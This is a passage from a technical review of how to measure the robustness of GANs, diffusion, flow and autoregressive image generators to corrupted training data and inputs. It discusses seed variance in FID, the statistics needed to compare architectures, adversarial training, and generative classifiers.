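Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured this luck in *The FID Lottery*. They trained several hundred SiTs (Scalable Interpolant Transformers), flow models built from Transformers, to generate ImageNet pictures of a requested class. In the central experiment, they trained a medium-sized version, SiT-B, 25 times with the same recipe but different training seeds. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network with different sampling seeds and calculated the FID of all 250 sets.

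FID averaged 34.74 and ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation across the ten image sets from each network was 0.14 on average. Across the 25 networks' mean scores it was 0.44, a coefficient of variation of 1.26%, so retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images.

Error bars usually cover only the variation between sets of generated images, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. A lab that trains one SiT-B and generates ten sets of images would report a 95% interval of about ±0.1 points (own calculation), but the score from a second training run would probably fall well outside it.

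Larger models and longer training lower the FID but hardly change its relative variation.

| Model | Mean FID, 200,000 steps | Coefficient of variation | Mean FID, 2 million steps | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S (smallest) | 71.2 | 1.06% | 41.1 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 46.2 | 1.05% | 23.3 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 28.9 | 1.48% | 14.8 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL (largest) | 27.5 | 1.61% | 14.5 | 1.42% |

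Across 76 combinations of model size and training time, the coefficient ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. Even these small differences can equal a lot of training, because scores improve slowly late in training. The best SiT-XL run needed only about half the training to reach the score that the worst one had after 2 million steps. (The paper gives the speed-up as 2.0 in one place and 1.82 in another.) If a new method seems to train 1.3 times as fast as a baseline, but each was run only once, the difference may therefore be due to the seed.

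### Where the variation comes from

SiT training has three intended sources of randomness: the initial parameters, the order of the images, and the noise that flow matching mixes into the images at every step. Dufour and colleagues varied each one while keeping the other two fixed.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |
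| Noise in the loss | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial parameters | 0.294 | 67% |
| Order of the images | 0.221 | 50% |

The variances of independent effects add up, unlike their standard deviations. Here the three variances add up to 129% of the total (own calculation), so the sources overlap. In another experiment, Dufour and colleagues combined ten sets of initial parameters with 15 combinations of image order and noise. The set with the best average came first in only 5 of the 15 combinations. A seed that did well on clean data may therefore perform no better than other seeds on corrupted data.

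With all three sources fixed, only tiny rounding differences between parallel processors remained. These still produced visibly different parameters, but the standard deviation of FID was just 0.047.

Luck may well affect some architectures more than others. The noise in the loss was the largest source of variation between runs for SiT, and ordinary autoregressive training has no such noise. GANs draw new random inputs at every step, and their two networks also affect each other. Corruption can add further variation, because the result can depend on which images are damaged when an experiment corrupts, say, 30% of them.

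### Guidance changes which run is best

The scores so far are for images generated without guidance. Dufour and colleagues then tuned the guidance strength for each of the 250 combinations of training and sampling seed. They used golden-section search, which tries two strengths within a range, discards the end of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. This took about 14 FID calculations per combination.

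With guidance, mean FID fell from 34.74 to 7.42, and the coefficient of variation roughly halved, to 0.67%. But the ranking of the networks changed. The rank correlation between the scores with and without guidance was 0.73, and 8 of the 25 networks moved by at least five places.

Guidance can distort a measured robustness drop in two ways. If one architecture uses it and the other doesn't, the comparison partly measures the effect of guidance. If a lab tunes the guidance strength on the model trained on clean data and reuses it for the one trained on corrupted data, the drop also includes the effect of an unsuitable setting. Even an error of 0.05 in the strength changes FID by about as much as a new sampling seed does.

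Dufour and colleagues repeated their analysis with DINOv2 features in an appendix. Retraining mattered 4.8 times as much as resampling, the three sources of randomness came in the same order, and the coefficient of variation for SiT-B was 0.86%. The two extractors ranked the 25 networks almost identically (rank correlation 0.99), so switching extractors doesn't remove the effect of a lucky run. The DINOv2 distance had a lower median variation than FID at every model size, but only barely for the largest model (1.43% against 1.44%). Tuning guidance for FID didn't reduce the variation in the DINOv2 distance, which was 0.94% afterwards.

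Recall, which measures variety, was the exception because resampling caused over three times as much variation in it as retraining. The calculation draws a neighbourhood around each generated image, so every new set of images moves all the neighbourhoods. An experiment on whether corruption reduces variety therefore needs several sampling seeds as well as several training runs.

### How large a difference in robustness has to be

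Comparing the robustness of two architectures takes four trained models. Let K be the FID after training on clean data and C the FID after training on corrupted data, for architectures A and B. The ratio of their robustness drops is

R = (C_A / K_A) / (C_B / K_B).

If R is 1, corruption multiplied both scores by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a sum:

ln R = ln C_A − ln K_A − ln C_B + ln K_B.

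An error of 1.3% in a score changes its logarithm by about 0.013. If the four errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of ln R is √(4 × 0.013²) = 0.026. In 95% of experiments, R is within 1.96 × 2.6% = 5.1% of its true value. A gap of less than about 5% between the two ratios is inconclusive.

Training n models in each of the four conditions divides this limit by √n (own calculations).

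| Training seeds per condition | Models trained | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 12 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 1.6% |
| 26 | 104 | 1.0% |

The limit guards against false alarms, but an experiment can still miss a real difference. If the true gap were exactly 5.1%, about half of all single-seed experiments would measure a gap below the limit. The true gap has to be about 7.3% with one seed, or 3.3% with five, for an 80% chance of exceeding the limit. The table's limits also assume that the 1.3% variation is known. A lab that estimates the variation from its own 20 models needs a gap of about 2.5% instead of 2.3%.

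These limits are stricter than the advice of Dufour and colleagues, who suggest treating FID gaps below about 2% as inconclusive. Even for two single models on clean data, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.96 × √2 × 1.3% = 3.6%.

If one compares increases instead of ratios, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

0.013 × √(K_A² + C_A² + K_B² + C_B²).

In the earlier invented example, the GAN's FID rose from 20 to 24 and the diffusion model's from 5 to 15, so the increases differ by 6 points. The formula gives 0.46 points, so chance could explain a difference of up to 0.9 points, far less than 6. The largest scores contribute most to the sum in the formula, so a model with a poor FID makes the comparison less precise.

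The assumption that the clean and corrupted runs are independent can fail. If a lab trains both with the same seed, they may be lucky together, and part of the luck then cancels out in the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit for one seed falls from 5.1% to 3.6%. The experiment with ten sets of initial parameters suggests that luck carries over only weakly when other things change, so a lab would have to measure the correlation before relying on it.

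Choosing the best of several runs can also bias the comparison. Suppose a lab trains ten models on clean data, keeps the best and compares it with a single model trained on corrupted data. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, or 2.0% here. The clean score is then too good by that amount, so the model looks less robust than it is.

Some published gaps are far too large to be explained by one lucky run. In the CelebA-HQ results of Urbański and colleagues, noise multiplied the FID of the diffusion method by 5.4 and that of the flow method by 2.0, so R is about 2.6. If the architecture did not cause this gap, the training recipe is a more plausible explanation than the seed.

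### Does the 1.3% hold for corrupted data?

Dufour and colleagues measured the variation for one kind of flow model trained on clean ImageNet, and they warn that it isn't a universal constant. The variation may be different for GANs or for models trained on corrupted data. Li and Dong's comparison of diffusion losses suggests it can be much larger. With 30% of the images corrupted, the coefficients of variation for the two losses described earlier were 32% and 25% (own calculation).

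If both corrupted scores in a comparison varied by 30%, R could be as high as 2.3 by chance alone (own calculation). A spread of 30% is probably not typical, because the model it was measured on was small and briefly trained, and three runs give only a rough estimate. But one can't assume a spread of 1.3% either.

The training recipe also affects how much results vary between runs. When Dufour and colleagues tried ten learning rates, 3 of the 10 smallest networks failed completely at the highest one, with FIDs above 300. One SiT-B run had an FID of 31.3 with tuned guidance, while the others were around 17. Corruption could bring a model closer to this kind of failure, as it stopped GPT-2 from converging at its original batch size in Peng and Jin's experiments. When some runs fail, the scores no longer follow a bell curve, and the number of failed runs is more informative than a mean and a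 standard deviation.

Research on other kinds of model gives another reason for caution. Dufour and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2022), which showed that equivalent models can disagree on data unlike their training data. "Underspecification" means that several solutions fit the training data equally well, and which one a run finds depends on chance. One classifier might recognise cats mainly by their fur and another mainly by their outline. Both do well on ordinary photographs, but only the second still works when blur removes the fur.

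Close agreement between runs trained on clean images therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement between runs trained on corrupted ones. The parallel with D'Amour and colleagues' result is inexact, because their result concerns data that differ from the training data, while a generator trained on corrupted images has already seen the corruption. Even so, a lab needs repeated runs in both conditions.

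### Unexplained jumps in video diffusion

In *Corruption-Aware Training of Latent Video Diffusion Models for Robust Text-to-Video Generation*, Maduabuchi, Chen and colleagues (2025) corrupted the training captions of a video diffusion model to make it more robust. Some versions changed words, and others added noise to the caption's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the caption inside the model. They scored the models by Fréchet video distance (FVD), a Fréchet distance computed on features from a video network.

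The next table shows two kinds of embedding noise. Uniform noise changes each number in an embedding by a random amount within a fixed range. Batch-centred noise is stronger for captions that differ more from the rest of their training batch. WebVid-2M contains captioned web videos, and UCF-101 contains clips of human actions.

| FVD | No noise | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
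| WebVid-2M, batch-centred | 520 | 521 | 502 | 360 | 379 | 475 | 456 |
| UCF-101, batch-centred | 502 | 506 | 508 | 555 | 524 | 926 | 922 |
| WebVid-2M, uniform | 520 | 522 | 443 | 574 | 445 | 525 | 455 |

Maduabuchi and colleagues call the percentages noise ratios, but they are corruption rates only in the versions that change words. With embedding noise, every caption gets noise, and the percentage sets its strength.

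Each value comes from a separately trained model, apparently only one per setting. Twelve kinds of corruption at six levels, plus one model without corruption, make 73 models, which is how many Maduabuchi and colleagues report training (another passage gives 67). They mention means and standard deviations over three random seeds in an appendix, but these were probably sampling seeds, since multiple training seeds would have required more models. For SiT, sampling seeds account for only the smaller part of the random variation in the results.

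The jump on UCF-101 from 524 to 926 is probably a real effect of strong noise, since the separate model trained at 20% scored almost the same. The results for uniform noise are harder to believe. FVD alternately falls and rises as the noise gets stronger, and there is no obvious reason why 5%, 10% and 20% should be better than 7.5% and 15%. If the strength made no difference, the six models would be six repeats with a coefficient of variation of 11% in FVD (own calculation).

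The other test sets don't settle the question, because the scores on all four come from the same model. The model trained with 7.5% uniform noise had the worst FVD of the six models on every test set, as one would expect if that single run had gone badly.

Some entries also look like copying errors. One method has an FVD of 440.28 on two different test sets at 2.5%, and 446.78 on both at 15%. The reported 12.3% improvement on UCF-101 depends on the 440.28 figure.

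Maduabuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with an autoregressive video model, so we can compare two architectures. The table shows FVD with batch-centred noise divided by FVD without noise on MSR-VTT, another set of captioned videos (own calculation). A lower ratio is better.

| FVD relative to no noise | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
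| Autoregressive | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The lead changes three times as the noise gets stronger. If each score varies by 11%, chance could explain values of R up to about 1.5. The largest in this table is 1.3 (own calculation), so none of the six comparisons is conclusive. All six also use the same two models trained without noise. If one of these had an unlucky run, noise would seem to help that architecture at every level. The diffusion model is also larger, with about 2.3 billion parameters compared with 0.6 billion for the autoregressive one.

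### Equal tuning for both architectures

More runs reduce the influence of luck, but they can't show whether the architecture or the recipe caused a difference. In the classic paper *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues found that most of the reported gains of new GANs disappeared once every method had the same tuning budget, according to Dufour and colleagues' summary.

Unequal tuning can create a gap between two equally good architectures. Suppose that randomly chosen recipes give both architectures FIDs with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. The best of 5 recipes then scores 30.7 on average and the best of 50 scores 22.0 (own calculation, assuming a bell curve). A lab that tries 50 recipes for its diffusion model and 5 for its GAN would, on average, find the diffusion model almost 9 points better.

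If the gap between two models were the same on clean and corrupted data, it would cancel out when comparing how much their scores increase, but not when comparing the ratios of their scores. But the gap may not be the same, because labs usually tune on clean data and the best recipe may be different for corrupted data. In Peng and Jin's ImageNet experiments, changing only the training budget changed whether wrong labels seemed to help or hurt.

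Retuning the training recipe for corrupted data shows the best an architecture can do, whereas keeping the clean recipe shows what happens to someone who doesn't know about the corruption. The retuned result also depends on which images are used for tuning. If the target is the clean distribution, picking the recipe with the best FID against clean images uses information that someone with only corrupted data wouldn't have.

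Even routine tuning decisions can change results by more than the 5% limit. Dufour and colleagues compared ten learning rates. Without guidance, the highest rate gave the best FID for every model size, although it was the one at which some runs failed. With tuned guidance, a lower rate was best. Using the rate chosen without guidance made the guided FID of SiT-B and SiT-L 7.7% to 11.5% worse.

### Averaged parameters and flat minima

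Many labs use a running average of a diffusion model's parameters from many training steps instead of the final parameters. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compared this averaging with a method that aims for a flat minimum, a set of parameters where small changes barely affect the loss.

The method is called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, the algorithm first moves the parameters w a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

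ŵ = w + ρ · ∇L(w) / ||∇L(w)||.

It then calculates the gradient at ŵ and uses it to update the original w. Training therefore favours parameters whose surroundings also have a low loss.

Lee and colleagues tested the models by rounding their parameters from 32 to 8 bits after training. These are the results for one diffusion model on CIFAR-10, with 20 denoising steps.

| Training method | FID, 32 bits | FID, 8 bits |
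|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.47 | 48.02 |
| Parameter averaging | 10.63 | 20.65 |
| SAM | 9.01 | 8.94 |
| SAM and averaging | 7.00 | 7.20 |

Averaging alone cut the FID by more than two-thirds, so a comparison between a diffusion model with averaging and a GAN without it would be badly confounded. With SAM, rounding did almost no harm to the model. But SAM's benefits depend on the dataset. On FFHQ, with 100 denoising steps, SAM without averaging raised the FID from 7.53 to 12.43.

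Rounding damages the model, not its training data, so these results don't show that flat minima help with corrupted images. Lee and colleagues prove that flatness protects against certain changes in the data distribution, but only for a simplified network with one trainable layer. The ICML 2026 version of *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* makes the same general claim about robustness in its abstract. Training on corrupted images with and without SAM would test it directly.

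### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has shown large effects when training data is corrupted. In image classification, it means training on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead the model. *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to diffusion.

A classifier should give the same answer for an image with and without the alteration. Demanding this of a diffusion model ruined it, with an FID of 356.9 on CIFAR-10. A denoising network has to estimate the noise in an image, so if one adds a small perturbation δ to the image, the estimate should grow by δ. Briglia and colleagues therefore added this term to the usual loss:

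||ε_θ(x_t + δ, t) − [ε_θ(x_t, t) + δ]||².

Here ε_θ is the network's noise estimate for the partly noised image x_t. The algorithm starts with a random δ and adjusts it in the direction that changes the estimate most. The penalty makes the network respond more smoothly, so isolated or noisy training images have less influence. The method doesn't require knowing which images are noisy or how strong the noise is, but training takes 2.5 times as long.

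They then trained DDPM with and without this term on clean images and on sets in which 90% of the images had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They always calculated FID against clean images.

| FID | Standard, clean data | Standard, noisy data | Adversarial, clean data | Adversarial, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 | 102.68 | 28.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 3.49 | 96.03 | 19.83 | 16.53 |
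| LSUN Bedroom | 9.90 | 95.85 | 57.13 | 44.27 |

On all three datasets, standard training is better with clean data and adversarial training is better with noisy data. On CIFAR-10, the increase in FID from clean to noisy data differs by 99 points between the two training methods (own calculation), although the architecture is the same. The effect is smaller on ImageNet, where adversarial training reduces the FID on noisy data from 129.4 to 80.3.

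Much of this difference comes from the choice of target. Under the clean target, a standard model scores poorly for learning the noise correctly, while adversarial training smooths away the noise along with some real detail. That loss of detail would explain why adversarial training's clean scores are so much worse. Under the corrupted target, the standard model would probably score better.

The type of perturbation also matters. Training with random perturbations instead of adversarial ones gave an FID of 68.04 on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.2, better than standard training. At a noise level of 0.1, it gave 79.21, worse than the 58.05 of standard training. The number of denoising steps can also change the ranking. On clean CIFAR-10 images, standard training is clearly better with 1,000 steps, but adversarial training is better with 500 steps, with an FID of 24.34 compared to 28.07.

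Suppose a GAN's FID rises from 20 to 40 on the same noisy CIFAR-10 images. The GAN looks far more robust than the standard diffusion model, whose FID rises by 95 points, but less robust than the adversarially trained one, whose FID falls by 4 points. Repeating every run with 25 seeds wouldn't resolve this, because the difference between the two diffusion models comes from their training recipes rather than random variation between runs.

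## What changes when the corrupted input reaches a model after training?

Someone who mistypes a prompt or uploads a blurry photo wants the model to work despite the corruption, so the clean target is almost always the right one for corrupted inputs. But the architectures take different kinds of input, which are hard to corrupt equally.

A GAN takes a list of random numbers, called its latent vector, and sometimes a class label. A diffusion model takes an array of starting noise and usually a label or prompt. An autoregressive model takes a prefix, which is the tokens before the ones it generates. One can add 0.2 to every number in a latent vector or in the starting noise, but an autoregressive model has no such numbers because its randomness comes from drawing each token. Deleting every tenth token corrupts a prefix, but this can't be done to a GAN, which has no prefix. Any text-to-image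 model can receive a misspelt prompt, but this comparison can also be confounded because a text encoder usually processes the prompt first. A generator may therefore look robust only because its encoder handles spelling mistakes well.

### Turning image generators into classifiers

Researchers can compare different generative models by giving them a common task, such as naming the object in a distorted picture. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) did this in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* with three text-to-image models that had not been trained to classify images. Imagen is a diffusion model that works on pixels, Stable Diffusion is one that works on compressed codes, and Parti is an autoregressive model that works on image tokens.

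If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule says that the most probable class y for an image x is the one with the highest p(x | y). Jaini and colleagues put each class name into the prompt "A bad photo of a …". For Parti, they multiplied the probabilities of the image's tokens given that prompt. Diffusion models don't provide this probability directly, so they added noise to the image, had the model remove it under each prompt, and calculated

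error(y) = average over t and ε of w_t · ||x − x̂(x_t, y, t)||².

Here x_t is the image with noise ε at level t, x̂ is the model's estimate of the original, and w_t is the weight of that noise level. If the image shows a dog, the model should restore it better with the prompt for "dog" than with the prompt for "cat". The predicted class is the one with the smallest error.

One study tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti as classifiers on 17 sets of difficult images. Twelve sets contain distortions of varying strength, such as blur and noise, and the other five contain sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures. Average accuracy was 71% for Imagen, 69% for Stable Diffusion and 58% for Parti. These scores don't measure how much accuracy each model lost relative to clean images, so Parti might be a weaker classifier in general rather than a less robust one.

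Jaini and colleagues note that the models differed in size, training data, training time, input resolution and text encoder as well as architecture, and conclude that no single factor can explain the differences in results. Imagen received images at 64 × 64 pixels, Parti at 256 × 256 and Stable Diffusion at 512 × 512. Shrinking a noisy image can average out some of the noise, which may have helped Imagen. The number of prompts can matter as much as the model. CLIP scored 55% with one prompt per class and 71% with 80 prompts, a larger gap than the one between Imagen and Parti.

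### Later tests with opposite conclusions

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compared models trained on ImageNet. VAR is an autoregressive model that generates an image from coarse to fine. Their improved VAR classifier scored almost as well as a diffusion classifier on ordinary photographs (89.3% against 90.3%) but much worse on sketches (34.0% against 53.7%). They suggest that the diffusion model is more robust because it learned to remove noise. However, a classifier based on a flow model scored only 3.9% on sketches, so the best and worst generative classifiers in this test both came from the group of diffusion and flow models.

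*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with RandAR, an autoregressive model that can process image tokens in any order. The paper compared ImageNet models of similar size at the same resolution, using noise and JPEG compression at severity level 3 of ImageNet-C. The results for the largest models follow, with drops calculated for this report.

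| Classifier | Architecture | Clean accuracy | With noise | Drop in points | With JPEG | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAR | Autoregressive | 81.3% | 65.2% | 16.1 | 75.1% | 6.2 |
| LlamaGen | Autoregressive | 55.9% | 35.9% | 20.0 | 39.1% | 16.8 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 77.2% | 50.5% | 26.7 | 66.1% | 11.1 |
| SiT | Flow | 69.7% | 31.1% | 38.6 | 53.7% | 16.0 |
| VAR | Autoregressive | 63.0% | 14.6% | 48.4 | 33.6% | 29.4 |

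The smallest and largest drops both occur in autoregressive models. VAR is less robust than DiT and RandAR is more robust, so the two papers don't really contradict each other. With noise, LlamaGen loses fewer points than DiT but keeps about the same share of its clean accuracy (64% against 65%; own calculation).

The way researchers turn a generator into a classifier also affects the result. RandAR's score is an average over 20 token orders. For a smaller version, using 20 orders instead of one raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9% on ordinary photographs and from 35.1% to 46.9% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions. For DiT, Sudakov and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the noise levels with the same trained network. Accuracy on clean images was 75.1% with equal weights, 66.3% with the weights from the usual bound on the probability, and 12.6% with another common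 choice. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) also cites work showing that diffusion classifiers are sensitive to the choice of noise levels.

Autoregressive image models have a further weakness because they rely on a tokenizer to turn the image into tokens. When Chen and colleagues slightly perturbed the features inside VAR's tokenizer, 69% of the tokens changed, although the reconstructed image looked almost the same. Averaging the probabilities over ten such perturbations raised the basic VAR classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%. Some of VAR's fragility may therefore come from the tokenizer rather than from predicting tokens in sequence.

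A model that classifies images well may not generate them well. The larger LlamaGen model had a better FID than the smaller one (2.62 against 3.80) but classified clean images less accurately (55.9% against 64.0%). These tests measure how well a model recognises damaged images, which may not predict how well it generates images from a damaged prompt.

### The same task with damaged text

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained text classifiers from scratch on the same nine datasets to avoid differences in training data. They then deleted or replaced random tokens in the test texts and recorded what percentage of tokens they had to corrupt to reduce each model's score by 10%. A higher percentage means a more robust model.

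| Damage needed for a 10% drop | Deleted, 6 layers | Deleted, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 53.3% | 54.4% | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 46.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 51.1% | 46.7% | 21.1% | 22.2% |

The diffusion model was the most robust of the three in every column, perhaps because it was trained to restore hidden tokens, which resembles coping with deleted words. The two autoregressive versions differ only in where the label goes. The label-first version calculates how probable the whole text is given each label, while the label-last version reads the damaged text and then predicts the label. Moving the label to the end made the model more robust to deletions but less robust to replacements.

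Some of the gaps are small. All the averages are consistent with a test that raised the damage in steps of 10 percentage points. If the test worked that way, diffusion's 4.4-point lead over the label-first model for replacements with 6 layers is a total difference of four steps across all nine datasets (own calculation).

Kasa and colleagues also found the label-first model less robust than an ordinary classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* had found an advantage for generative classifiers, but Kasa and colleagues point out that it tested changes in the kind of data rather than random damage to tokens.

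### Shifting the starting noise

Diffusion models start from noise whose values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In *Synthetic Shifts to Initial Seed Vector Exposes the Brittle Nature*, Mao, Kotyan and colleagues (2023) changed this noise and used a separate classifier to check whether the images still showed the requested object. Adding 0.2 to every noise value reduced Stable Diffusion 2.1's score from 71.6% to 6.4%.

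They describe such shifts as slight because the shifted bell curve still overlaps the original by 92%. But that figure applies to a single value, and Stable Diffusion starts from 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 of them. The mean of that many independent values has a standard deviation of only 1/128, so a mean of 0.2 is over 25 standard deviations from zero (own calculation), and ordinary sampling would essentially never produce it. The overlap is an even worse guide when the starting values are sorted by size. Sorting leaves the overlap at 100%, but sorting all the values reduced accuracy to zero.

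Mao and colleagues also report that accuracy falls twice as fast when they add a constant as when they add a random amount between zero and a maximum. This is a difference in calibration, because a random amount between 0 and 0.2 averages 0.1. The results are nearly identical when the two kinds of shift have the same average.

| Average shift | Accuracy, constant shift | Accuracy, random shift |
|---|---|---|
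| −0.15 | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| −0.10 | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| 0.05 | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| 0.10 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 0.15 | 33.2% | 33.1% |

The scoring networks add their own uncertainty. Classifier accuracy was highest with a small positive shift, while the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, was highest with a small negative one, though both differences were small. The shifts also gave the images a purple or green tint, so the classifier may have missed some objects that were still there. The size of the drop also depends on the score. With the largest random shift, accuracy fell by 54% and the CLIP score by only 18% (own calculation).

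Under the same random shifts, an older diffusion model called GLIDE hardly changed. GLIDE generates pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion generates compressed codes, so Mao and colleagues conclude that diffusion on compressed codes is more brittle. However, GLIDE also used more denoising steps, with 150 plus another 27 to enlarge the image, compared with 50 for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's accuracy also fell more slowly with guidance than without it.

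### When the sampler adds fresh noise

The sampler, the procedure that runs the denoising steps, could also explain part of GLIDE's stability. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, while others are deterministic, so the starting noise alone fixes the image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Blessing of Randomness*, prove that these two kinds respond differently to a wrong starting distribution. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions agree. In the ideal case of a perfectly trained network, going from noise level t to a lower level s with fresh noise gives

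D_s = D_t − ∫ g(τ)² · F(τ) dτ, integrated from s to t,

where g sets the amount of fresh noise and F is another measure of the mismatch, which is positive as long as the distributions differ. The mismatch therefore shrinks. With a deterministic sampler, D_s = D_t.

Suppose the real data, like the starting noise, follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ideal deterministic sampler then returns its starting noise unchanged, so a shift of 0.2 in the noise remains 0.2 in the output. A sampler that adds fresh noise multiplies the shift by √ᾱ, the factor by which the image is scaled at the highest noise level. If √ᾱ is 0.01, the shift shrinks to 0.002 (own calculation). If GLIDE's sampler added fresh noise and Stable Diffusion's didn't, this could explain some of the difference between them.

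In this example, the randomness repairs the input. Randomness can also make a model look robust by making the worst inputs harder to find. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then takes it out before classification. The aim is to remove small changes that an algorithm made to mislead the classifier.

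The purifier normally draws new random numbers for each run, so a change to the input that works against one run may fail in the next. Liu and Wei fixed these numbers, so the search for a misleading change and the final test used the same ones.

| Accuracy on misleading images | New random numbers | Fixed random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 29.5% |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so fixing the random numbers didn't damage the purifier. Most of the apparent robustness came from the mismatch between the search and the test. Averaging over many random draws during the search reduced the CIFAR-10 score only to 59.3%, so this common precaution doesn't solve the problem.

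Real users get fresh random numbers, so the higher score reasonably describes practice if nobody can predict or repeat the draws. It doesn't show that the model handles a given damaged image well. Fresh draws would also give a random diffusion purifier an advantage over a deterministic GAN, because only the GAN would face changes that fit it exactly. Fog and typing errors don't adapt to a model's random numbers, so for them fresh draws mainly make individual results more variable.

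The choice of sampler still affects accuracy when the random numbers are fixed. At one noise setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.7% with the standard DDPM procedure, 10.9% with deterministic DDIM, and 34.9% when Liu and Wei skipped the initial noising and ran only the denoising steps.

### Does robustness to bad training data carry over?

The evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to expect that a model that learns well from corrupted data will also handle corrupted inputs well. Jaini and colleagues trained the classifier ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used in diffusion training. The classifier relied more on shape and less on texture, but its accuracy on the 17 difficult test sets rose only from 56% to 57%. Sudakov and colleagues added noise to RandAR's tokenizer features during training. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.0% on ordinary photographs but fell slightly on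 three sets of unusual images. They didn't report this comparison for noisy or compressed images, where a benefit would be most likely.

The rankings also differ between corrupted training data and corrupted inputs. Peng and Jin judged autoregressive language models more robust than image diffusion models to corrupted training data, while Kasa and colleagues found text diffusion models more robust than autoregressive ones to corrupted inputs. These studies used different models, tasks and scores, so they can't show that the order would reverse if the same models were tested on both kinds of corruption.

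A model could plausibly tolerate errors in its training data but handle corrupted input poorly, or the reverse. Peng and Jin's GPT-2 was trained to predict wrong targets from clean text, so its training included no damaged prefixes. A text diffusion model is trained to fill gaps even when its training text is perfect, but if that text contains errors, the same training teaches it to reproduce them.

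## What would a careful comparison look like?

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a GAN, a diffusion model or an autoregressive model is most robust to corrupted photographs. It first has to decide whether to study corruption in the training images or in the inputs to the trained model, because the two need different experiments. Suppose it chooses the training images.

Next, the lab chooses the corrupted distribution as the target and measures how well each architecture learns it. If the target were the clean distribution, each model would need a method for correcting the damage, and the lab might end up comparing those methods rather than the architectures. For each corruption, the reference set consists of photographs that no model trained on, damaged in the same way as the training images.

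The lab uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of face images shrunk to the same size. It corrupts every training image with noise, blur or fog, at three levels each, and also trains on clean images. All three models work directly on pixels, because a tokenizer trained on clean images would give one architecture information that the others lack. The lab trains every combination five times.

### A statistical model of the scores

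For a Fréchet distance S, the lab can write

ln S = m + A + D + AD + C + DC + AC + ADC + r + e.

The starting point is the diffusion model on clean CIFAR-10 images, and each term adds a difference from it.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Log score of the diffusion model on clean CIFAR-10 |
| A | How much another architecture's score differs on clean CIFAR-10 |
| D | How much the diffusion model's score changes on clean faces |
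| AD | How much the gap between the architectures changes on clean faces |
| C | How much a corruption at a given level changes the diffusion model's score on CIFAR-10 |
| DC | How much that change differs on faces |
| AC | How much more the corruption raises another architecture's score on CIFAR-10 |
| ADC | How much that extra rise differs on faces |
| r | Luck of the training run |
| e | Luck of the generated sample |

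A log scale suits FID scores because random variation between training runs changes them by a roughly constant percentage, at least for the flow models that Dufour and colleagues tested.

The claim about robustness depends on AC, the interaction between architecture and corruption. On CIFAR-10, fog changes the diffusion model's log score by C and the GAN's by C + AC, so their robustness drops differ by AC. A measures only which model is better on clean data. Anything that multiplies all architectures' distances by the same factor, such as a reference set with less varied images, changes C but not AC.

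The model compares ratios. A lab that cares about increases in points can instead fit the same terms to S itself. It has to choose the scale before seeing the results, because the two scales can give different rankings.

Lee and Pak used a related model for FID on different reference sets. They tested whether the datasets' slopes differed before looking for an explanation. The lab can likewise check whether the AC and ADC terms together improve the fit before interpreting any single term.

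### What should differ between training runs

A new training seed usually changes the initial parameters and the order of the images. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared sources of randomness on five tasks, such as classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They repeated training 200 times for each source while fixing the others. Drawing a new sample of the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial parameters generally caused less than half as much.

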